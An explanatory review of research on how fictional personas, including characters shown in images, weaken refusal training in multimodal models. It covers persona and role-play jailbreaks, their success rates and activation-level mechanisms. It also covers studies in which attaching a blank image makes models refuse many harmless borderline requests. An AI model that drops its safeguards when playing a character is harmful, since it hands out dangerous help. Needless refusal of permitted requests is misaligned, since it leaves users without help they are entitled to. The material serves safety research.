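# Fictional personas in images and the refusal behaviour of multimodal models

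## Refusal training, images and personas: the background

A multimodal model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and replies in text. Developers train such models to decline harmful requests. The training mostly works when someone types the request plainly, but it works less well in some other settings, such as role play. A model that would otherwise decline a request will sometimes grant it when playing a fictional character. Some experimenters have presented that character in an image instead of in the text.

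A model that declines a typed request for help with a fraud may answer the same request if the user shows it a picture of an invented swindler and asks it to speak as that character. *Visual-RolePlay* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared these two approaches on a test set of 400 harmful requests. LLaVA-v1.6, an open model of the time, gave a harmful and relevant answer to 7.75% of the requests in plain text and to 38% when it spoke as a pictured character.

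The jump has at least four possible causes: the model was speaking as someone else, part of the input was an image, the request was written in that image, and the character came with a bit of story. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a language model takes in images and what refusal training consists of.

### How a picture reaches the language model

Most multimodal models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector (also called a connector or adapter) and a language model. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the arrangement as one formula:

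p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. The vision encoder E cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patch. The projector P, a small network, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The term emb(q) is the question in the same format, and the semicolon means that the image and question vectors are joined end to end. The language model f then processes the combined sequence and produces its answer piece by piece, as it would for text alone.

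*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that divides images into patches 14 pixels square. Its connector merges every block of four patches into one vector, so an image 560 pixels on a side takes up as much of the input as 400 tokens (words or fragments of words). Shapourian and colleagues note that most multimodal models use the same parameters to process image and text tokens.

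Lee and colleagues compared the average image token with the average text token inside GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters, and found that the two grew more alike in later layers. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.02 where the tokens enter the model to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. The similarity in late layers could be a reason to expect refusal to carry over from words to pictures, but the early layers, where image tokens have almost nothing in common with text tokens, could be a reason to doubt it. A cosine between two averages is too coarse a measure to establish whether a refusal learned on text will also occur when an image conveys the same meaning.

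### Why the safety examples have been mostly text

The order of training gives a stronger reason to expect trouble. In the sequence that Shapourian and colleagues describe as typical, developers start with an existing vision encoder and fit the connector to a pretrained language model, keeping the encoder and language model frozen. They then fine-tune all the parts together on instructions that involve images. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score rewards the better attempts. Images are therefore introduced late, after the model has learned language, and often refusals, from text.

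Lee and colleagues took this to the extreme by keeping GLM-5.2 frozen throughout and training only a projector of about 50 million parameters. The model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about pictures, when it was given the pictures, and 42.3% without them. It could now use images, but its own weights had not changed, so any disposition to refuse in those weights must predate the image training.

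When developers do train the whole model on images, they focus mostly on visual skill. *LoopVL* (2026) lists four data collections for supervised fine-tuning, totalling 16.81 billion tokens, all of them general sets of visual exercises. Safety data for images came later than the models. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) names VLGuard, from 2024, as the first fine-tuning dataset made specifically for multimodal safety. SPA-VL, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, followed in 2025. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues tested six leading models for *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), and they write in its lay summary that safety training "relies almost entirely on text examples". This claim is easier to verify for open models than for commercial ones, whose developers publish little about their training mixtures.

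Some developers now include images in the language model's pretraining, an approach called native multimodal pretraining. This introduces images earlier in training but does not by itself add any to the refusal examples.

### Refusal training and the two ways it fails

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training uses examples of harmful requests answered with refusals, and comparisons in which people or other models mark the safer of two replies as the better one. This makes refusal a more probable continuation of a harmful request, rather than giving the model a list of forbidden requests to check, so anything that shifts the probabilities can change whether the model refuses.

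Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing means disobeying an instruction or writing an improbable continuation. Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective itself, so a larger model would have it too. The objective used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, includes a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model and a term for predicting ordinary text, so the optimiser trades safety against both even during safety training.

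The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than refusal training does, so the model understands some inputs that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues showed this by writing 32 harmful requests in an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered 34% of the requests, which made it less safe here than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify.

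A persona works mainly through competing objectives, which is how Wei and colleagues classify role play. Detailed instructions to play a character draw on the model's training to follow instructions, and once a reply has begun in the character's voice, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue in that voice than to refuse suddenly. The model may well detect that the request is harmful and still answer it. An image works mainly through mismatched generalisation, because the model can interpret the picture but its refusal training included few examples like it. A picture alone is not enough, since Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* that a harmful request beside an unrelated, harmless image rarely succeeded on most models.

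This division is only approximate. An unusual enough character may also fall outside the refusal examples, and a picture can carry instructions that compete with safety, as typed ones do. Wei and colleagues offered both types as hypotheses, which they could check only indirectly because the models were proprietary. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) nevertheless extended the terms to multimodal models, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) used the second to explain why techniques that a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination. In Wei and colleagues' own tests on GPT-4, the strongest combination, which drew on both failure types, succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests, while none of its components that they tested alone exceeded 50%. A character in a picture also combines the two types.

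### Personas, message roles and who is attacking whom

In this field, "role" can mean a persona or a message role. A persona is the character a model speaks as, such as its default assistant character or a pirate. A message role is a label that records where a piece of text came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists five: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. These labels also indicate how much authority the text has. System prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool outputs as information, not commands (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026).

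OpenAI's pirate example shows that a model's persona can change while the message roles stay the same. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the request implicitly overrides a guideline against swearing. The request still carries the user label and the reply the assistant label. The pirate persona gains no extra authority, and the "root" rules, which no user can override, still apply. The specification therefore allows a persona to use bad language but not to produce anything dangerous. Models sometimes go further, contrary to the specification.

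Images are at the bottom of the same ordering. OpenAI gives them, like tool outputs and quoted text, no authority by default, so the model should treat a command written in an image as information unless someone with authority has told it otherwise.

The ordering also matters for distinguishing a jailbreak from a visual prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its refusal training should prevent, and the person who sends it usually wants the forbidden answer. In a visual prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in an image so that the model obeys them instead of its user. Suppose a user photographs a café's noticeboard and asks for the opening hours, but someone has pinned up a note telling AI systems to recommend the café next door. Refusal training doesn't help here, because recommending a café is harmless. The rule that models should not take orders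 from images is what should protect the user. That rule helps little in the swindler example, because the user who supplied the picture is also making the request. Experiments with pictured characters are therefore jailbreaks, even when the request is written inside the image.

Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. Ye and colleagues apply it to any low-authority text that usurps the authority of a higher role, including jailbreaks that imitate a system message. They add that jailbreaking in general is a broader category.

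### Counting successes and refusals

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = requests that receive a harmful and relevant answer ÷ all requests

Both conditions are necessary, because a model that misreads a picture may produce something unpleasant but unrelated to the request, and a relevant reply may politely explain why the idea is bad.

Studies differ in how they decide which answers count as successes. Wei and colleagues labelled thousands of replies by hand. Most later studies use an automatic judge, a second model that grades the first one's answers. Ma and colleagues used two, one for harm and one for relevance. Chen and colleagues used a judge that records whether the model refused and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores the average of its two ratings, rescaled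 to run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as a success, so an answer rated 3 on both scales just qualifies. Azulay and colleagues were stricter. Three judges graded each reply on a four-step scale, and only the top grade, for clear and usable compliance, counted as a success. A vague, partial answer could therefore be a success in one study and a failure in the other. Judges also make mistakes, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

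The number of tries matters just as much. An ensembled attack success rate counts a request as a success if at least one of several variants gets through, so it depends on how harmful answers are spread across requests as well as on how many there are. If ten requests are each tried in five variants and five of the fifty answers are harmful, the rate per try is 10%. The ensembled rate is 50% if the harmful answers belong to five different requests, but 10% if they all belong to one.

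Real results fall between those extremes. One attack that Azulay and colleagues tested on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 15.1% of requests with one try and on 40.9% with five. If each try had an independent 15.1% chance of success on every request, five tries would have succeeded on about 56% of requests, so some requests were probably much harder to get through than others.

Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, placed harmful requests in up to five comic-strip templates each. On GPT-5.1, individual templates succeeded on between 2.5% and 26% of requests, at least one template succeeded on 39%, and plain text succeeded on 6.5%. Part of the gap between 39% and 6.5% arises because the first figure allows several tries per request and the second allows only one. The 39% figure is the right one for assessing the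 risk from a persistent attacker, but measuring what a picture or a character adds requires the same number of tries in both conditions.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also needs to be measured. Tan and colleagues paired their harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same sensitive topics. In plain text, GPT-5.1 refused 9% of the harmless requests and Qwen2.5-VL 72B refused 34%. Pictures and characters can each push a model towards refusing too little or too much. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) describes models that overlook a dangerous detail in an image and models that read too much into a sensitive but innocent one. In 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 withstood every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless control request under the same role-play prompts.

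## How playing a character weakens refusal in text

Persona jailbreaks began in text. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, users shared prompts telling it to play a character without its usual restrictions. The best known was DAN. People wrote these prompts by hand, and developers updated their models to resist them.

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to invent personas suited to each of 43 categories of forbidden content and to write the prompts for them. Over 1,935 answers per model, the share that a judge marked as harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% on the open model Vicuna-33B and from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2. The true rates were probably higher, because the judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a sample the researchers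 labelled by hand.

These figures don't show how many refusals the personas overturned, because the near-zero baseline probably mixes refusals with harmless answers. Some of the questions were innocuous in themselves. One asked how a person might spread their views widely, which GPT-4 has no obvious reason to refuse, though a model playing a propagandist may answer it with propaganda. The attack also worked best where the harm lies in the opinion expressed. In the xenophobia category, 96% of answers were harmful, averaged over the three models.

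Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, measured refusals and harmful answers separately. They started from descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films and used an automatic search to find variants that made models refuse less. On 520 harmful requests, the best variant cut GPT-4o's refusals from 99.2% to 0.8%, but harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4% because the model deflected most requests instead of refusing them. The persona had more effect when combined with a separate attack based on persuasion, raising that attack's success rate from 54.6% to 71.2%.

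Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on GPT-4o-mini to find a persona that elicited harmful answers. On a second set of requests, the model gave harmful answers 45.1% of the time with this persona, compared with 28.8% with the persona selected to avoid refusals, even though it also refused more often (23.7% compared with 3.4%). A low refusal rate is therefore a poor indicator of harm, at least for personas.

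A role-play prompt usually contains more than a character. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four such prompts and divided each into a persona, a scenario around the request, and instructions about the task and the answer's format. The complete prompts lowered refusal rates on four open models from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. They also tested every combination of the parts. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4.

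That comparison puts the persona at a slight disadvantage because it was added last. If the instructions alone added 53.7 points, the scenario and instructions together must already have succeeded on at least 53.7% of requests, so the persona could have added at most 46.3 points. The four prompts also used rather sober characters, placing the request in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis. A professional analyst may well weaken a model's refusal less than a swindler or a demon would.

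### Finding the assistant among 275 characters

All these experiments use text to set the persona and measure its effect only in the model's answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the persona in the model's activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Researchers often find that a property such as a character trait corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, with activations lying further along it when the property is stronger.

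Lu and colleagues used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 human and non-human roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They paired every prompt with the same 240 questions, chosen so that different characters would answer differently, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work.

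A second model judged whether each answer played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that did not play the role and averaged the middle-layer activations over all the words of the rest. The resulting role vector summarises the model's internal state while it plays that character. Some roles had two vectors, one for full and one for partial performances, and each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

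They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors, a small number for vectors with thousands of entries. The later components differed from model to model, but the first was nearly the same in all three. It ran from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan at one end to the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other.

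Lu and colleagues also had the models answer the same questions without a role, to see where the default assistant falls among the roles. They scaled each component from 0 to 1, with the most extreme roles at the ends. The default assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine leading components. So characters differ inside these models mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

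The Assistant Axis turns this observation into a definition:

a = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here d is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and r₁ to rₙ are the role vectors for fully played roles. The axis a points from the average character to the default assistant. The projection of an answer's activations onto a measures how close the answer is to the assistant, with higher values meaning closer. Lu and colleagues preferred this definition to the first principal component because that component might not capture the same thing in other models. In the models they studied, the two directions were similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

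Traits at the assistant end include transparent, grounded and flexible. Traits at the far end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic, and the roles there include hermits, pilgrims, actors, ghosts and whales. The scale does not run from good to evil, since a hermit is at the far end but is harmless.

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations of two base models, which had no such training, towards the assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and friendly, helpful people. Later training apparently moved the model into a region of the activation space that had already formed during pretraining.

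Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the original, so the choice of roles matters little. Language matters more, since the similarity to their English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili when they repeated the procedure in 30 other languages. The model's default state also tended to lie nearer the role-playing end of the English axis in languages with less text on the web.

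A single number also doesn't show how much of the assistant remains when a model plays a character. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate, often interpretable features, on a small Gemma model. They compared the default assistant with four role-played personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories that the model wrote. At the three depths they examined, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. The model therefore remains largely the assistant when it plays a janitor, but not when it narrates a story about one. The study did not test refusals, but its results are a reason not to assume that a persona and a story weaken refusal in the same way.

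### Distance from the assistant and later harm

Lu and colleagues tested persona jailbreaks on the same three models, using 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a question from Shah and colleagues' data. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the persona. The personas came from a set designed to comply with harmful requests, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of leaving the assistant persona from the effect of adopting a bad one. Some of the questions are also as mild as those described above.

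A two-turn experiment comes closer to separating them. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten questions unrelated to the role or to any harmful request. Lu and colleagues recorded where that answer fell on the Assistant Axis, then asked a harmful question in the second turn. They paired each of the 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions, about 1.2 million combinations, and calculated how often each first turn led to a harmful response.

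The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often a harmful answer followed, with a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the square of the correlation), though that is a lot for a measurement made before the model has seen the harmful question.

The choice of character also affects how often the model gives harmful answers. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Answers close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the default persona makes harmful traits possible. Whether the model then behaves harmfully depends on the character it has adopted.

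A model can also stop refusing without leaving the assistant persona. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the activations of two small models. The direction was nearly orthogonal to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine of 0.10 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the model became more compliant without becoming much less like an assistant. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of its answers actually complied. Most of the rest were incoherent or leaked fragments, so the experiment is stronger evidence of how easily refusal can break than of how much harm follows.

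Users can also move a model along the axis without asking for a character. In conversations simulated by Lu and colleagues, the models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or editing, but drifted away from it when the subject was emotional problems or the model's own nature. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell. Similarly, in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used personality questionnaires to show that planted conversation history could largely reverse the traits a system prompt had set, though they did not measure refusals.

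A model can also drift back toward its assistant persona. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it answered one unethical question after another. The user then asked for a series of ordinary explanations, and the activations moved back into the assistant's usual range. Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. The instruction to play the broker was still in the conversation, which suggests that the model's current state mattered as well as its instructions. But this was a single conversation, and the question Qwen refused was not one it had answered earlier.

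A correlation with the axis does not show that movement along it causes the harm. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, reports that fine-tuned models had moved away from the assistant end, but that preventing this movement did not change how much they endorsed the claims in their training material. The causal evidence is better for persona jailbreaks. When Yoo and colleagues pushed activations towards the assistant end, harmful help under one such jailbreak fell from 51.1% to 22.9% across nine languages.

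### Why a character weakens refusal

One explanation is that the model predicts what the character would say. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view. On this view, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Refusing harmful requests would then be a habit of the Assistant, and a model simulating another character would be less likely to refuse.

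This account predicts the difference between the angel and the demon. *Story Imprinting* (2026) supports it with evidence from models trained on stories in which helpful and unhelpful characters each behaved in a distinctive way. The default assistant picked up the habits of the more helpful characters, but a model whose system prompt made it sarcastic could pick up those of the sarcastic character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examined activations in a model fine-tuned to have an evil character. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated the direction for that character, while failed direct requests left it near its baseline. However, a model without that fine-tuning may not have an evil character to the same degree.

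Prediction doesn't fully explain how models play characters, because they play villains less well than heroes. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested models on characters from across the moral range and found that their portrayals became less faithful as the characters became worse, most of all for deceit, manipulation and selfishness. The assistant's scruples evidently persist to some extent when it plays a character, which fits the shared features that Danilov and colleagues found. Refusal can also fail without a change of persona. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that strings of near-gibberish can break it, although no sensible reading of them calls for a more obliging character, and they attribute this to faults in how the model renders the Assistant.

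Another possibility is that the fiction makes the request look harmless. If so, the model's internal signs of harm should weaken at the request itself. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The difference between the average activations for the two sets is a measure of how sharply the model distinguishes them. Call this difference r for plain requests and δ for requests inside the role-play prompt. The score is

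ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where ⟨δ, r⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors and ‖r‖ is the length of r. A score of 1 means that role play has left the distinction at full strength along its original direction, and a score of 0 means that nothing remains of it there.

When role play had turned a refusal into an answer, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the model's reply. When the model still refused, the score at those opening tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. So the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had much less influence where the reply began. When the researchers added the missing difference back at that point, refusals returned, and in the best settings the model refused every request. However, they had tuned the correction on the same requests.

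Zhong and Li's results are consistent with this. Adding a refusal signal to Llama at an early layer did not restore refusals under the compliant persona, but adding it at late layers partly did. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in late layers, so a jailbreak could suppress one and leave the other. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the explanation, in which the model fails to detect the harm. It is weaker evidence against a subtler form, in which a scenario may make a request seem proper to answer whether or not it is harmful. The scenarios in Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts, which were professional rather than fantastical, did add 38.4 points.

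The remaining explanation is competing objectives, in which the instruction to play a role conflicts with the training to refuse. Several findings favour it. The instructions about the answer were the most effective part of Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts. Wei and colleagues found that an attack with no character, only rules about how to reply, stopped working when they reversed the rules. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) put models through classic psychology experiments and found that either of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona, as one would expect if having a role matters more than which role it is. GPT-4o's deflections in Zhang and colleagues' study also fit, since the model replied in the manner it was instructed to use while its safety training still governed the substance.

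*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) offers more direct evidence of two opposing influences. Role play added a persona component, distinct from refusal, to the activations. Strengthening refusal alone left the attack succeeding 38.0% of the time, and also removing the persona component cut this to 17.5%. The persona component pointed partly against refusal in models that do not use the standard transformer design, but partly in the same direction as refusal in transformers, so the result may not carry over to most models in use.

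Competition alone does not easily explain the difference between the angel and the demon, since the model is told to play a part in both cases. It could explain the difference if playing a demon properly requires harmful answers and playing an angel does not, but the competition would then depend on what the model predicts the character would do. The model also works out who the character is from the instruction to play it, so most experiments change the instruction and the evidence about the character at once. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* suggests separating them by assigning personas with no traits, such as a bare name, and checking whether refusals still fall, but it did not run that test.

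## How attaching an image changes refusal

When a character is shown in a picture, part of its effect could come from the presence of an image rather than the character. Many researchers hold that safety learned on text does not carry over to images. This could mean that models refuse less reliably when a picture conveys the harmful part of a request, or that attaching any picture, even an empty one, makes them less likely to refuse harmful requests. The evidence for the first claim is mixed. The second is true of some models, but several widely used ones refuse far more often when an empty image is attached.

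### How an image can make a harmful request look safe

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, propose that an image could weaken refusal by moving the model's activations in the direction that normally marks a harmless request, so that the model treats a harmful request as safer than it is. They analysed LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, two open models from 2023.

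Zou and colleagues built pairs of inputs to isolate the effect of the image. One input in each pair had a written request and a related picture, and the other had the same request with a caption that replaced the picture and conveyed roughly the same content. Some requests were harmful and some were harmless. For each input, they recorded the activation at the last token, just before the model begins its reply.

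The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using these activations. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in the middle layers with captions, but only about 65% accurate with pictures. A classifier trained on the captioned versions and applied to the pictures labelled about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones, so most of its errors were harmful requests labelled as safe.

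Two vectors describe the shift at a given layer:

s = (average activation for harmless text) − (average activation for harmful text)

m = (activation with the picture) − (activation with the caption)

The vector s points from harmful to harmless, and m is the change in activations that the picture causes. If the two point the same way, the picture has made the request look safer. Zou and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between m and s was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. Attaching a blank image to harmful text also shifted activations towards the harmless side, so the researchers attributed the shift to the visual modality itself rather than to what a picture shows.

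This comparison is only a correlation, so the better test is to remove the shift and see whether refusals return. Zou and colleagues split m into a part that lies along s and a part at right angles to it:

safety-relevant part = (m·s / ‖s‖²) s

safety-irrelevant part = m − safety-relevant part

Here m·s is the inner product of m and s. The correction subtracts the safety-relevant part from the activation with the picture. It keeps the rest, which should contain information from the picture, such as colours and the arrangement of objects.

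Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. If harmful text averages (1, 1) and harmless text averages (5, 4), then s is (4, 3) and ‖s‖² is 25. If a harmful request has the activation (2, 0) with a caption and (3, 7) with the picture, then m is (1, 7). The inner product m·s is 1 × 4 + 7 × 3 = 25, which equals ‖s‖², so the safety-relevant part of m is s itself, (4, 3), and the remainder is (−3, 4).

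The inner product of an activation with s measures how safe the input looks. It is 7 for the average harmful text and 32 for the average harmless text. The request scores 8 with the caption but 33 with the picture, so the picture makes it look slightly safer than the average harmless text. Subtracting (4, 3) from (3, 7) gives the corrected activation (−1, 4), which scores 8 again. The corrected activation still differs from the captioned version by (−3, 4), so it keeps the visual information.

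On MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests that come with images, the correction cut the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 69.3% to 39.7% when the images contained writing. The model's score on a test of visual skill barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4. The method needs a caption for every image, so it is likely to fail when the caption omits the dangerous detail.

On the same benchmark, pictures did not consistently weaken refusal, even in these older models. When the images were generated pictures of the subject without any writing, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate was 45.4%, compared with 49.2% for plain text. Two of the other four models also had slightly lower rates with such pictures than with text. The effect varied widely by topic. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the pictures raised the rate from 10.2% to 25.1% for illegal activity but lowered it from 59.6% to 18.8% for malware.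 Zou and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so some of the replies they counted may have been harmless. The large and consistent increases came from images with writing in them, where the model's tendency to follow written instructions may also play a part.

### The same request with an empty image

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models each request twice with identical text, once alone and once with a blank canvas. The canvas was the same image file every time, so it contained no information about any particular request. The researchers added no filters or other defences.

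They tested four commercial and seven open models. The requests included 100 neutral instructions, 100 borderline ones that sound harmful but are not, and 100 harmful ones from the same benchmark as the borderline set. The table gives the main results as percentages, first without the canvas and then with it. A dash marks a missing measurement.

| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
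|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 → 3 | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

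Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the borderline requests in plain text and 63% with the canvas, but the canvas did not change how often it refused neutral requests. Its threshold for refusing seems to have dropped, so it refused requests it would normally have judged just acceptable. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL-8B followed much the same pattern. The commercial models gave similar results on a third harmless set, matched by topic to a set of harmful requests, with Claude's refusals rising from 3% to 36%.

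Pairing the requests makes these differences easier to test. The researchers looked only at requests whose outcome changed and asked whether the changes went in one direction more often than expected by chance. They also collected both versions in the same run, because the commercial models sometimes answer the same request differently when it is repeated, even at settings meant to prevent this.

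The first borderline sample covered only deception and harassment, because it was the first 100 requests in a benchmark file sorted by topic. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the three commercial models that had shown the effect, with 30 requests from each of ten topics. Attaching the canvas raised refusals by 52.3 percentage points for Claude, 36.3 for GPT-4o mini and 34.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, about as much as in the first sample or more. Claude refused 158 requests with the canvas that it had answered without it, and the reverse happened for only one request. Refusals rose in all 30 combinations of model and topic, and 26 of these rises remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

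The canvas also prevented some harmful answers. Attack success fell by 18 percentage points for Claude, 6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 5 for GPT-4o mini. The last two drops amount to six and five requests, and only the drops for Claude and Flash-Lite were significant at the 5% level. The evidence that the canvas causes extra refusals of harmless requests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents harmful answers.

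Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up a share π of all requests, the canvas pays for itself only when one harmful answer is at least k times as bad as one needless refusal, where

k = ((1 − π) / π) × (rise in needless refusals / fall in harmful answers)

If 1% of requests to Claude are harmful, this gives 99 × 51/18, or about 280. The calculation treats all harmless requests as borderline, but most ordinary requests are neutral, and Claude refused neutral requests no more often with the canvas. So 280 is too high for a general-purpose assistant. It is more relevant to a service whose users often ask about sensitive subjects.

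### What the models are responding to

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the rise in refusals was specific to a blank canvas by attaching a line drawing of a rabbit instead. In the run that compared the two images, Claude's borderline refusals rose by 48 points with the drawing and 54 with the canvas. The two images also had about equal effects on GPT-4o mini. The rabbit had a much larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a rise of 52 points against 23 for the canvas.

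Other irrelevant details of the image also affected refusal in some models. Flash-Lite's refusal rate on borderline requests was 22 points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B refused more as the canvas grew, and its rate was 16 points higher at the largest size than at the smallest. The image's colour, size, shape and content made little difference to GPT-4o mini's response.

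A larger image takes up more of the input, so Qwen3-VL-8B might have been reacting to input length. The researchers tested this by padding the text with irrelevant sentences. The model refused 54% of the borderline requests in plain text, both without padding and with about 2,300 tokens of it. With a canvas that took up the same number of tokens, it refused 86%.

Mentioning an image did not explain the effect on Qwen3-VL-8B either. When every request came with a system message about images, worded to be true with or without an attachment, attaching the canvas still raised the refusal rate from 59% to 79%. No request went from refused to answered when the canvas was attached.

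A system message describing the image as a placeholder to be disregarded reduced the rise in Claude's refusals only slightly, from 54 points to 42. With the same message, refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 15% in plain text to 47%, although the canvas alone had not affected them.

A further test on Gemini 2.5 Flash used no images. The model refused 14% of borderline requests without a system message and 24% with a short system message telling it to respond to the text. When the message also told it to disregard any attached file, refusals rose to 40%, although there was no file. Replacing "file" with "image" made almost no difference. The model evidently refuses more often when it has a system message of any kind, and more often still when that message mentions an attachment.

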